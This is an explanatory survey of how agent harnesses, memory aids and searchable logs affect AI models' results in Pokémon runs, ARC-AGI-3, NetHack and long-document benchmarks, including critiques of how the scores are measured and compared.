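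For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots. Zooming adds no information, because the enlarged picture comes from the same pixels, but it can help a model that reads small details badly. Opus 4.7 needed it to tell which way some arrows pointed in the Rocket Hideout, but saw the Victory Road switches without it. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model could see images in greater resolution.

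Better vision is the most plausible explanation for the win, since it improved at exactly the point where earlier models had failed. But the new harness also allowed longer sequences of button presses, which made it quicker to run from unwanted battles. Opus 4.7 also happened to throw away an item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier models had used Dig to escape from caves when stuck, which undid their progress. Seeing the switch was not always enough to solve a puzzle either. In one case, Opus 4.7 took nearly a day to push a boulder further left, towards a switch that already appeared in its notes and saved screenshots. The obvious check would have been to run Opus 4.6 with the new harness, but nobody appears to have done this.

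### Comparing runs

Opus 4.7 needed far fewer steps than its predecessors to make progress, but each of its steps could contain more button presses. Some viewers think it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Progress is also hard to measure on a single scale, because the game lets players do many tasks in different orders, and Opus 4.7 often left one dungeon unfinished to try another.

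These step counts are easy to misattribute. For example, the figure of 112,000 steps is almost certainly the time Opus 4.5 spent in a single dungeon, the mansion on Cinnabar Island, as a detailed history of the stream reports. A less detailed account gives it as the length of Opus 4.7's entire run. The mansion reading fits the other counts from Opus 4.5's run. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., 50,000 inside it, 8,000 in the Safari Zone and 112,000 in the mansion, which comes to 199,000, and viewers later counted 230,000 when it was stuck in Victory Road. The 112,000 figure should not be used as Opus 4.7's total without separate evidence.

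Hours are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on how quickly the model responds as well as how well it plays. Opus 4.7 took about 325 hours to finish Red.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to make such comparisons more rigorous. They argue that the earlier demonstrations did not separate the effects of the harness from those of the model, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the results. Their test covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. Agents receive video frames and basic data about their team, but no data about items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles. The researchers ran five models on the same harness, which included a pathfinding program, a way to look up knowledge, and helper agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives.

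Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Its slowest run therefore took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and on only a small part of one game. Most of the famous streams show only one run for each version of the model and harness, so a twofold or threefold difference between them may be chance.

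The shared harness included a pathfinding program, which could hide differences in how well the models navigate, and the models might have ranked differently with another harness. Karten and colleagues also found that in 2025 no frontier model in the competition made real progress without a sophisticated harness, but that soon changed.

### Fable 5's win from screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such tools. The run took just over 50 hours, about an hour less than GPT-5.5 needed with an extensive harness. An average person takes about 30 hours. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

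In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), the developer Qingze Hu tested Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 no longer needs help to read the screen. Hu's harness gave the model one screenshot per turn, the text of its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with the model's own summary. Playing a Chinese translation of FireRed, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The result supports Anthropic's claim, although it covers only one run and one of the eight badges.

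The run still depended on memory aids. Of the nine public Pokémon harnesses Hu looked at, only one showed the model nothing but screenshots, and that one had no memory mechanism and stopped at 100 turns. In an earlier test of Hu's notes system, a small model wrote that all movement directions failed, then relied on this note instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns. Hu added a rule to the prompt that the model should treat its notes as guesses.

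The prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon games, but Hu read through its reasoning and found signs that it did, which complicates the result. At turn 78 the model wrote a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City, 141 turns before the game first mentioned the parcel. Much later it recognised an ordinary opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. An instruction like this can't remove what a model learned in training, and full obedience is hard to define, since recognising a dialogue box also takes prior knowledge.

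Guides to these games are all over the internet, so every model has learned something like a walkthrough of Pokémon Red. This knowledge is stored in the weights, so it isn't an external aid by the definition used here. But it serves the same purpose as a list of turns through a maze, and it remains without the harness. It affected the earlier streams too. Gemini got past one city in its first run because it recalled that the way out was behind a tree on the east side. The knowledge could also mislead. PC Gamer reports that Gemini went looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in the remake.

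Memorised guides can't fully explain Fable 5's success. Claude 3.7 also knew the plot of Pokémon Red but couldn't find the stairs in the first room. Later models could follow the walkthrough better because they could see where they were and keep useful notes. Improvement between two models on the same well-known game is still informative, provided the newer one has not simply memorised more. This is less certain for Fable 5, because some observers suspect that its training data included earlier Pokémon runs. Hu also raises the possibility of special training, but stresses that there is no evidence to settle it.

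### An unfamiliar game

To find out how much the memorised guides helped, Hu ran the same model and harness on a fan-made game, described in *The Brave Wanderer* (2026). The game's Chinese version came out in January 2026, and the game is probably almost absent from Fable 5's training data. The player is a recruit of the villains, Team Rocket, and some of the maps are altered. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns.

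| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 got between 2.5 and 4.5 times as far in the familiar game as in the new one, depending on which ends of Hu's estimates one uses. In the new game, it still learned the menus, caught Pokémon, and won a rematch after writing a battle plan in its notes. It updated its notes about as often as in the familiar game, and the share of repeated frames was nearly the same, which suggests that it wasn't just going in circles. But it lacked a sense of where things were. At turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal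 their team, remarked on what it looked like, and walked on. When a quest later sent it to that building, it went back to its starting base instead. Near the end of the run it was still guessing where the Pokémon Center might be.

Hu points out that the fan-made game also has a harder maze near the start, so the gap reflects both the value of the memorised guides and the difference in difficulty. An earlier control run on Pokémon Crystal is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Fable 5 never got across one early route in 763 turns, but those turns included several restarts from the beginning. Hu thinks the model has memorised only an outline of Crystal's plot.

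Even so, a location tag or an automatic minimap could plausibly have prevented Fable 5 from losing the Pokémon Center. Fable 5 added a "MAP" field to its notes as a substitute, with its own shorthand for entrances and staircases, but it still lost a building it had seen. So although it finished FireRed without navigation aids, they might still help it in a place it doesn't know. Testing that would take a second run of the fan-made game with a minimap added, which Hu has ruled out because the aim is to see what the model can do unaided. Hu plans instead to rearrange FireRed's map and leave its graphics and rules alone. Fable 5 would then recognise everything on the screen, but its memorised directions would be wrong.

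## Retained reasoning and notes in ARC-AGI-3

Every Pokémon result is hard to interpret because models memorised guides to the games in training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, largely avoids this problem. It consists of 135 small games that its designers invented, most of which are secret. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harnesses differed mainly in what the model retained from one move to the next, and neither contained any advice about the games.

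### The games and the score

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move, or clicks a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and the game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out.

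Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet and keeps another 55 for a competition. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this requirement. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

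The score rewards finishing a level in few actions. If the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level, is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for the level, up to a maximum of 1.15. In ARC Prize's example, where the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions.

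Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A model that completes the first three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 28.6%, and one that completes five scores 71.4%.

Thinking, taking notes and calling tools don't count as actions, but moves made to relearn something forgotten do. Forgetting therefore lowers the score even when the player can recover. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and a model takes five extra ones to relearn what the keys do, it scores (20/25)², or 64%.

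### Why ARC Prize allowed only a minimal harness

At launch, the official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, and a harness can contain much of its builder's knowledge. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A subtler harness might contain general strategies for grid puzzles, which would raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

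ARC Prize also had evidence that such harnesses transfer badly. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its record of past moves by running Python code, an idea they later developed into a system called PRO-LONG. They worked with three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and solved all three in about as many actions as people need. ARC Prize then tried the harness on public games the researchers had not had access to. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of the game tr87, but 0% both with and without it on bp35.

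The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper draws the same lesson. But tr87 isn't one of the three games the paper names as the harness's targets. Unless the researchers had seen some version of it, the harness succeeded on one new game and failed on another, which suggests unreliable transfer rather than none. The two games also differ in difficulty, since half the human players finished tr87. But that difference doesn't fully explain the zero on bp35, where at least ten of the 14 people completed six or more of the nine levels.

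Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness, so it could read the grids and send valid moves. Its score of zero without the harness therefore had some other cause.

### What the harness discarded

Even the minimal harness included a memory aid. The prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. Other information was lost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when its model GPT-5.6 Sol played:

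1. The model received the current grid as text, along with earlier grids, moves and replies.
2. It reasoned privately about the game, then wrote a short visible reply that ended with an action.
3. The harness carried out the action and added the reply and the new grid to the history. It deleted the private reasoning.
4. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

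After each move, the model could see what it had done but not the plan behind it, unless it had put the plan in its reply. It had to work out the game again each time. Later, it also began to lose the record of its earlier moves.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters would hold about 42 grids at one character per cell. That may cover far fewer than 42 moves, because one move can produce an animation of several grids. In a later experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, described below, a limit of 175,000 tokens lasted only about six moves.

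Before OpenAI looked into this, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays of earlier models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of building on the idea. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move might behave the same way. Opus 4.7 instead tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, and it isn't obvious that a better memory would fix that.

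### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding agent. One was retained reasoning, which kept the model's private reasoning in the history from one move to the next. The other was compaction, which compacted the history instead of deleting the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

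GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% was on the semi-private games. Comparing it with the 38.3% from the public games would make the gain look almost fivefold, but the gain on the public games alone was slightly less than threefold. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was an official score on the semi-private games, so the two models had played different games with different harnesses.

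It isn't clear which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings. But neither setting contained any information about the games. Both are memory aids when classified by where their content comes from, because they give the model back its own reasoning or its own summary.

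Retained reasoning also matches the way OpenAI trains its models, so some of the improvement may have come from the familiar format rather than from the particular thoughts the model could reread.

### Two harnesses, two published scores

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, agreed with much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer could use. He admitted that companies would then run under different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he thought this was tolerable as long as testers reported the settings and costs clearly.

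ARC Prize now runs two harnesses and has said that it will publish both scores with labels.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning from earlier moves | Deleted | Kept, in a form only the provider can read |
| The model's visible replies | Kept until the history is too long | Kept until the history is too long |
| When the history is too long | Oldest messages dropped | Model's summary replaces the history |
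| Instruction to write down anything worth keeping | Yes | No |
| Code execution or web search | No | No |

With the Standard harness, Astra wrote itself very compact notes. One used about six words to record a turn number, Astra's position on the grid, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it was facing. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra also wrote solver programs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The costs cover the whole set of games and are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

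| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Adapter scored higher and cost less than Standard at every reasoning setting. Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter even at the lowest setting, well above its best Standard score. Extra reasoning raised scores a great deal when the harness deleted the results after each move, but hardly at all when the harness kept them. The small differences among the Adapter scores are probably due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test once and a single game is worth 1.8 points.

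The Standard score is oddly lower at low effort than at none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model with private reasoning switched off may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model would do some of that thinking in private and lose it.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with its human testers. Using the Adapter at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the run cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

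The 62.7% came from a harness, as did the score in The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize still defends the Standard test, arguing that it is the same for every company and supplies all the information a player needs. The model only has to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage that. This is reasonable to test, but it differs from the test people took, because they had no notepad but could remember what they had just been thinking. The Adapter score therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard score is a better measure of how well a model takes notes when it has little other memory.

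ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model without naming the harness. In November 2026 it showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which must come from the Adapter.

### When an agent can't look again

Suppose an agent in a game needs a code to open a door. If the code is painted on a wall, the agent can forget it and walk back to read it again. If a character said the code once and then left, an agent that forgot it would have to guess. A notebook would save the agent a walk in the first case, but in the second the agent can't reliably open the door without one.

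In October 2026, Raimondas Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tested this idea with short artificial tasks, described in *When the Harness Decides Success* (2026). The agent had to learn a fact, carry out routine steps, and then use the fact to choose among ten options. In some versions, it could use a step to look the fact up again. One harness kept the whole history. Another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, so the fact was gone by the time the agent needed it.

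| Correct answers out of 200 | Fact can be looked up again | Fact appears only once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, whole history | 200 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, recent turns only | 200 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, whole history | 198 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recent turns only | 200 | 0 |

Luna guessed and scored at about chance level. Haiku never chose any of the ten options once it had lost the fact, so it scored even lower.

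The failures in the last column are expected, because the task was built to produce them. The useful result is that the same loss of memory did not reduce success when the agent could look again. Someone who tested a memory aid only on tasks that allow a second look would conclude that it was worthless, or at best saved effort, even though the same aid could determine success or failure on a different task.

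Lencevicius also added a sentence to Luna's prompt inviting it to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward. ARC Prize's Standard harness uses the same instruction. On the tasks where the fact appeared only once, the added sentence raised success from 7.5% to 28.5%. Luna's notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of the episodes, but whenever they did, Luna used it. The weak point was therefore deciding what to write down, which is hard for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need.

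A harness that combined notes with automatic summaries kept 92% of the facts that Luna had worked out from clues, but only 43% of the facts that Luna had simply been shown. This may be because conclusions seem more worth saving than passing details.

For Luna, the harness that kept only recent turns also cost about three to four times as much as the one that kept the whole history, even though it used 10% to 16% fewer tokens. Dropping the oldest turns changes the start of the prompt, which loses the discount for reused computation. This may be one reason Astra's Standard runs cost more than its Adapter runs.

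Players of ARC-AGI-3 can recover some forgotten information, but not all of it. The current grid shows where everything is, and a player who forgets what a key does can press it again, which uses an action. But the human testers could not return to a level they had completed. If the same holds for a model, it can't recover a clue that appeared only in a completed level once the harness drops it. The model can't observe its deleted reasoning again either, although it may be able to reconstruct it if the evidence is still in view.

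The pattern also appears outside puzzle games. Lencevicius cites work by Mehta and Datta on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, in which dropping old turns cut success from 56.7% to 22%. Keeping the agent's plan in view did not restore the original success rate, so the agents must have needed other things from the history.

### Which component made the difference

OpenAI changed two settings at once, and ARC Prize's harnesses also differ in whether they include an instruction to take notes. To separate these effects, Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games with the Standard harness, the Provider Adapter and two versions in between. The first version summarized old messages instead of dropping them and was otherwise almost the same as the Standard harness. The second also removed the note-taking instruction. Adding retained reasoning to the second version gives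 the Adapter.

| Game | Standard: notes, old turns dropped | Notes and summaries | Summaries only | Adapter: summaries and retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 | 18.1 | 100 | 18.1 | 100 |
| sb26 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| r11l | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| cd82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter is 62.6 points. Introducing summaries raised the score by 53.8 points (86% of the gap), removing the instruction lowered it by 26.8 (−43%), and adding retained reasoning raised it by 35.5 (57%).

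The last figure measures the value of retained reasoning when the model has no notes, not its value in general. Lencevicius added retained reasoning only after removing the notes, and did not test a version with both. The two can partly substitute for each other, since both carry the model's conclusions forward, so each will look more valuable when the other is missing. The Adapter scored less than nine points higher than the run with notes and summaries. Most of that gain came from cd82, where the run with notes and summaries ended early because the model repeatedly failed to produce a usable action.

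The averages are not very informative because the games differ so much. In sb26, summaries were enough. In r11l, all ten human testers had finished the game, but Gemini never got past the second level with any harness, so these memory aids did not fix whatever stopped it.

The experiment is also very small, with one model, four games and one counted run for each combination, or 16 in all. Two runs of ft09 with the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1, so chance alone can produce a difference of 40 points. The version with only summaries ran three times on ft09 and scored 28.6, 71.4 and 18.1. The first run ended in an error. So did the second, because the model had used up its allowance for writing a summary, but that run counted under the original rules. After seeing how far it had got, Lencevicius raised the allowance and counted the third run instead. If the second run counts, the share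 for retained reasoning falls from 57% to 35%.

Lencevicius discloses all of this, along with several other problems. The four games were chosen partly because the Adapter was already known to help on them, so the size of the gap isn't typical. The larger summary allowance applied to only some of the runs. Two of the four Standard runs hit a 12-hour time limit after the model responded much more slowly than in the Adapter runs. The time limit doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Adapter still led by 54 points when Lencevicius scored only the first 150 actions of every run.

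There is therefore good evidence that Gemini did much better on these games with the whole Adapter than with the Standard harness. The evidence that summaries helped is moderately good, since the version with notes and summaries beat the Standard harness in all four games. It is still unknown how much retained reasoning adds to a harness that already has notes and summaries.

ARC Prize's own runs of the same model cover all 25 public games. With the Standard harness, Gemini completed 83% of the first and second levels it reached and 58% of those from the fourth onwards. With the Adapter, it completed 94% and 84%. The gap between the harnesses is wider in the later levels, as one would expect if a player needs to remember more as the game progresses. But a run ends at the first level the model can't complete, so these percentages mostly reflect where each run stopped. They don't establish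 whether the benefit of memory grows with the length of a game or the early levels were too easy to reveal it.

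## A searchable log of past events in PRO-LONG

Summaries and retained reasoning put a selection of the past into the context window before the agent knows what it will need. The agent could instead look up past events when a question arises. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Duke University group behind the early ARC-AGI-3 harness, develops this idea into a more general system. The harness writes every event to a file outside the context window, and the agent searches the file with ordinary code.

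Language models had outside memory before PRO-LONG. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues described retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages in a collection and adds them to the prompt. Many such systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In 2023, Packer and colleagues introduced MemGPT, which moved information between the context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. Later systems extracted facts or lessons from past events and stored those instead of the full text.

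Fox and colleagues argue that saving less in these designs makes the store easier to search but can discard a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. Recent models write code well enough to search a very large file, so the harness no longer has to limit what it saves.

### How the agent uses the log

After each action, the PRO-LONG harness adds an entry to logs.txt. Each entry records the action number, level, attempt and score, then the agent's short plan, the action it chose and the board that resulted. In one game the log passed 320,000 lines, enough for about 5,000 boards, while the agent's context window held about 250,000 tokens.

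Some searches are simple. The agent can list every line where the score changed, for example, to find the moves that completed a level. A more elaborate search took place when Claude Fable 5 was on level 7 of the game s5i5 and had already written a small simulator based on the rules it had inferred:

1. Fable 5 wrote a Python script that read its earlier actions from the log.
2. The script ran each action through the simulator to predict the next board.
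3. It compared each prediction with the board that the log recorded after that action.
4. Fable 5 used the result to correct one of its rules.

Notes would have been a poor substitute for the log, because a note written twenty moves earlier would have recorded what Fable 5 thought was important while it still had the rule wrong. The script could also check hundreds of boards and print only a few lines, so the search took up little of the context window.

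### Results on ARC-AGI-3

Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. Both versions had the same tools, could save their own notes and programs, and could take up to 500 actions in each of the 25 public games. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, with an average gain of 18.0. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

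PRO-LONG also did about as well as harnesses that other developers had built for these games, and it used far fewer tokens, with each kind of token weighted by its price.

| Model | PRO-LONG | Specialised harness | Tokens the specialised harness used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | WorldModeler, 45.1% | 5.8 times as many |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.4% | Arcgentica, 39.0% | Not reported |
| Fable 5, better of two runs | 82.1% | Schema, 84.4% | 4.2 times as many |

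WorldModeler gives the agent two helper agents and a prompt of about 600 lines, compared with about 30 lines in PRO-LONG. The savings are relative to elaborate harnesses like this, not to the plain coding agent. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 averaged 94.6% and cost about $1,500 for the whole set. Almost $300 of that went on bp35, the game where the group's earlier harness had scored zero with Opus 4.6.

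Some of the 18-point gain could have come from extra observations rather than better memory. The agent could submit up to 20 actions at a time. Without the log, it saw only the board after the last action, while the log recorded every board in between. Another version without the log had a tool that returned the intermediate boards. With GPT-5.5, it scored 3.0 points higher than the version that showed only the final board, so the extra observations probably explain a small part of the gain.

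Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later harness that reuses PRO-LONG's log. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with this harness on the 25 public games. The post contrasts this with Opus 5's official score of about 30%, but the official score came from different games and a harness with no coding tools, so the difference doesn't measure what the log added.

### Results on NetHack

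In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon more than 50 levels deep, and death ends the game for good. Fox and colleagues had agents play five games in a row and kept the log from one game to the next. The score is an estimate of how often human games end in a win after the character reaches the same depth and experience.

GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% on the best of its five games with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3, running on a much simpler harness, averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without. The log made only a modest difference in the first game of each series, when there were no earlier games to look up, so the agents with logs must have been using what had happened in previous games. But every game in a series started from the same random seed, so some of what they learned may have been specific to one dungeon.

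The best single game with the log scored 40.8%, compared with 20.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard. The comparison is uneven because 40.8% was the best of 50 games, most of them played with a record of earlier attempts, while Astra's score was the best of five independent games.

### Which parts of the setup mattered

Fox and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the agent's tools by giving GPT-5.5 the complete log on ARC-AGI-3 but restricting what it could do with the log.

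| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% with every tool but no log, about the same as with the log but no Python. It did much better with both. Python also lets an agent plan routes and test rules, so the 11 points it added are not all due to better searching.

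The writing tools added only 2.9 points. In another test, the harness wiped the agent's own files after every call. This lowered the score of the agent without a log by about four points, but PRO-LONG's score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Fox and colleagues conclude that notes add little to a full log. The evidence for this is a bit weaker than it looks, because the log includes the agent's plans and earlier analyses, so much of what the agent had written to itself was still there after the files were wiped.

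The log also made the size of the context window less important. When the harness compacted GPT-5.5's history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score fell without the log but rose slightly with it, to 44.3%, a change within the noise. The smaller window nearly halved the number of input tokens but didn't save any money, because a smaller share of them qualified for the discount on reused computation.

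The log's benefit varied widely between games. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log, which Fox and colleagues explain by noting that the current board shows most of what the player needs to know. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, improved enormously in both of these games when Lencevicius gave it summaries or retained reasoning. The two findings are compatible because Fox and colleagues' agent still had a long conversation history and its own notes when it lacked the log, and these gave it enough memory for the easier games.

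### A full record or chosen notes

A summary can leave out something as important as a user's allergy, so *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that consults summaries first and goes back to the raw record only when the summaries don't contain enough evidence. On questions about long conversations, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a system that always used the raw record, and it needed 54% fewer input tokens.

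The gap can be much larger when the agent has to work out why something failed. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve a harness for classifying texts by studying earlier attempts. The median harness it produced was 34.6% accurate when the agent saw only the earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it could search the full records. In a similar experiment in *MoMHa* (2026), summaries lowered the best accuracy from 41.0% to 34.9%, while full records raised it to 57.0%. Full records probably help more because a summary shows that an attempt failed but not which of several model calls went wrong.

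An agent can keep its full history without showing all of it to the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of agents that analyse scientific data about the Earth, compared several ways of retaining tool results. A long but limited history beat heavy compression by 13.7 points and the complete history by 5.3. With the complete history in the context window, agents reused rejected hypotheses and outdated numbers in later calculations. A log outside the window reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a search can still return an old value. The risk is probably lower in ARC-AGI-3, where a recorded board remains an accurate record of what happened at that move.

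A full record is also less useful when the agent needs a general lesson rather than a particular fact. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent for Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player assembles a deck of cards while fighting through a series of floors. They decided against retrieving similar moments from raw logs because two positions that look alike can require different play, depending on the order of the cards, the items the player holds and the route so far. Their agent received short strategy guides and summaries of past games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won three of ten games without either, six of ten with guides written by people, and six of ten with both guides and summaries. With so few games, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues also didn't let the agent search the logs with code, so their results don't show that PRO-LONG's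 method would fail in this game.

### When an aid makes results worse

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested whether harnesses help models work through long documents. In one task, the model received 700 memos and had to name exactly the 15 that contradicted the rest. No contradiction was visible in a single memo. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another that she is assigned to Monday at 9 a.m., so a third memo that puts the teacher of Algebra 101 on Friday afternoon must be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had these results:

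| Harness | Correct answers | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None; the model reads everything at once | 44% | $1.17 |
| mini-swe-agent | 100% | $0.58 |
| Recursive language model | 92% | $7.23 |
| OpenCode | 10% | $3.11 |
| ReAct with embedding search | 6% | $2.77 |

The memos came to about 65,000 tokens, so they fitted easily into the context window. The difficulty was combining hundreds of facts without missing a conflict. A model that read well could still score 44%. If it had an independent 94.7% chance of recognising each wrong memo and never accused a correct one, it would find all 15 in 44% of attempts, because 0.947^15 is about 0.44.

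With mini-swe-agent, a small harness that lets the model run commands, GPT-5.6 Sol collected the facts into a table and wrote a script that combined them and checked every claim. The model didn't have to keep track of the steps itself, which is also why an interpreter helped with the Tower of Hanoi. It also didn't have to keep rereading the memos.

OpenCode also gives the model files and commands, so the model could have written the same script. Instead it often reread the memos, or had separate model calls audit overlapping groups of them. It used about 2.5 million input tokens per attempt, close to the 3 million limit, so it probably ran out in some attempts. Pham and colleagues didn't establish which feature of OpenCode led the model to work this way, but the result still shows that having the right tool available is not enough.

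*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a harness that stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to examine parts of the prompt and can call itself on those parts. The recursive language model found most of the contradictions, but it used many model calls to do what one script could do. ReAct, the harness with embedding search, failed because it searched for memos on similar topics. Such a search may return several memos about Ms. Lee but miss the one that completes the contradiction, and the model has no way to be sure it has checked every claim.

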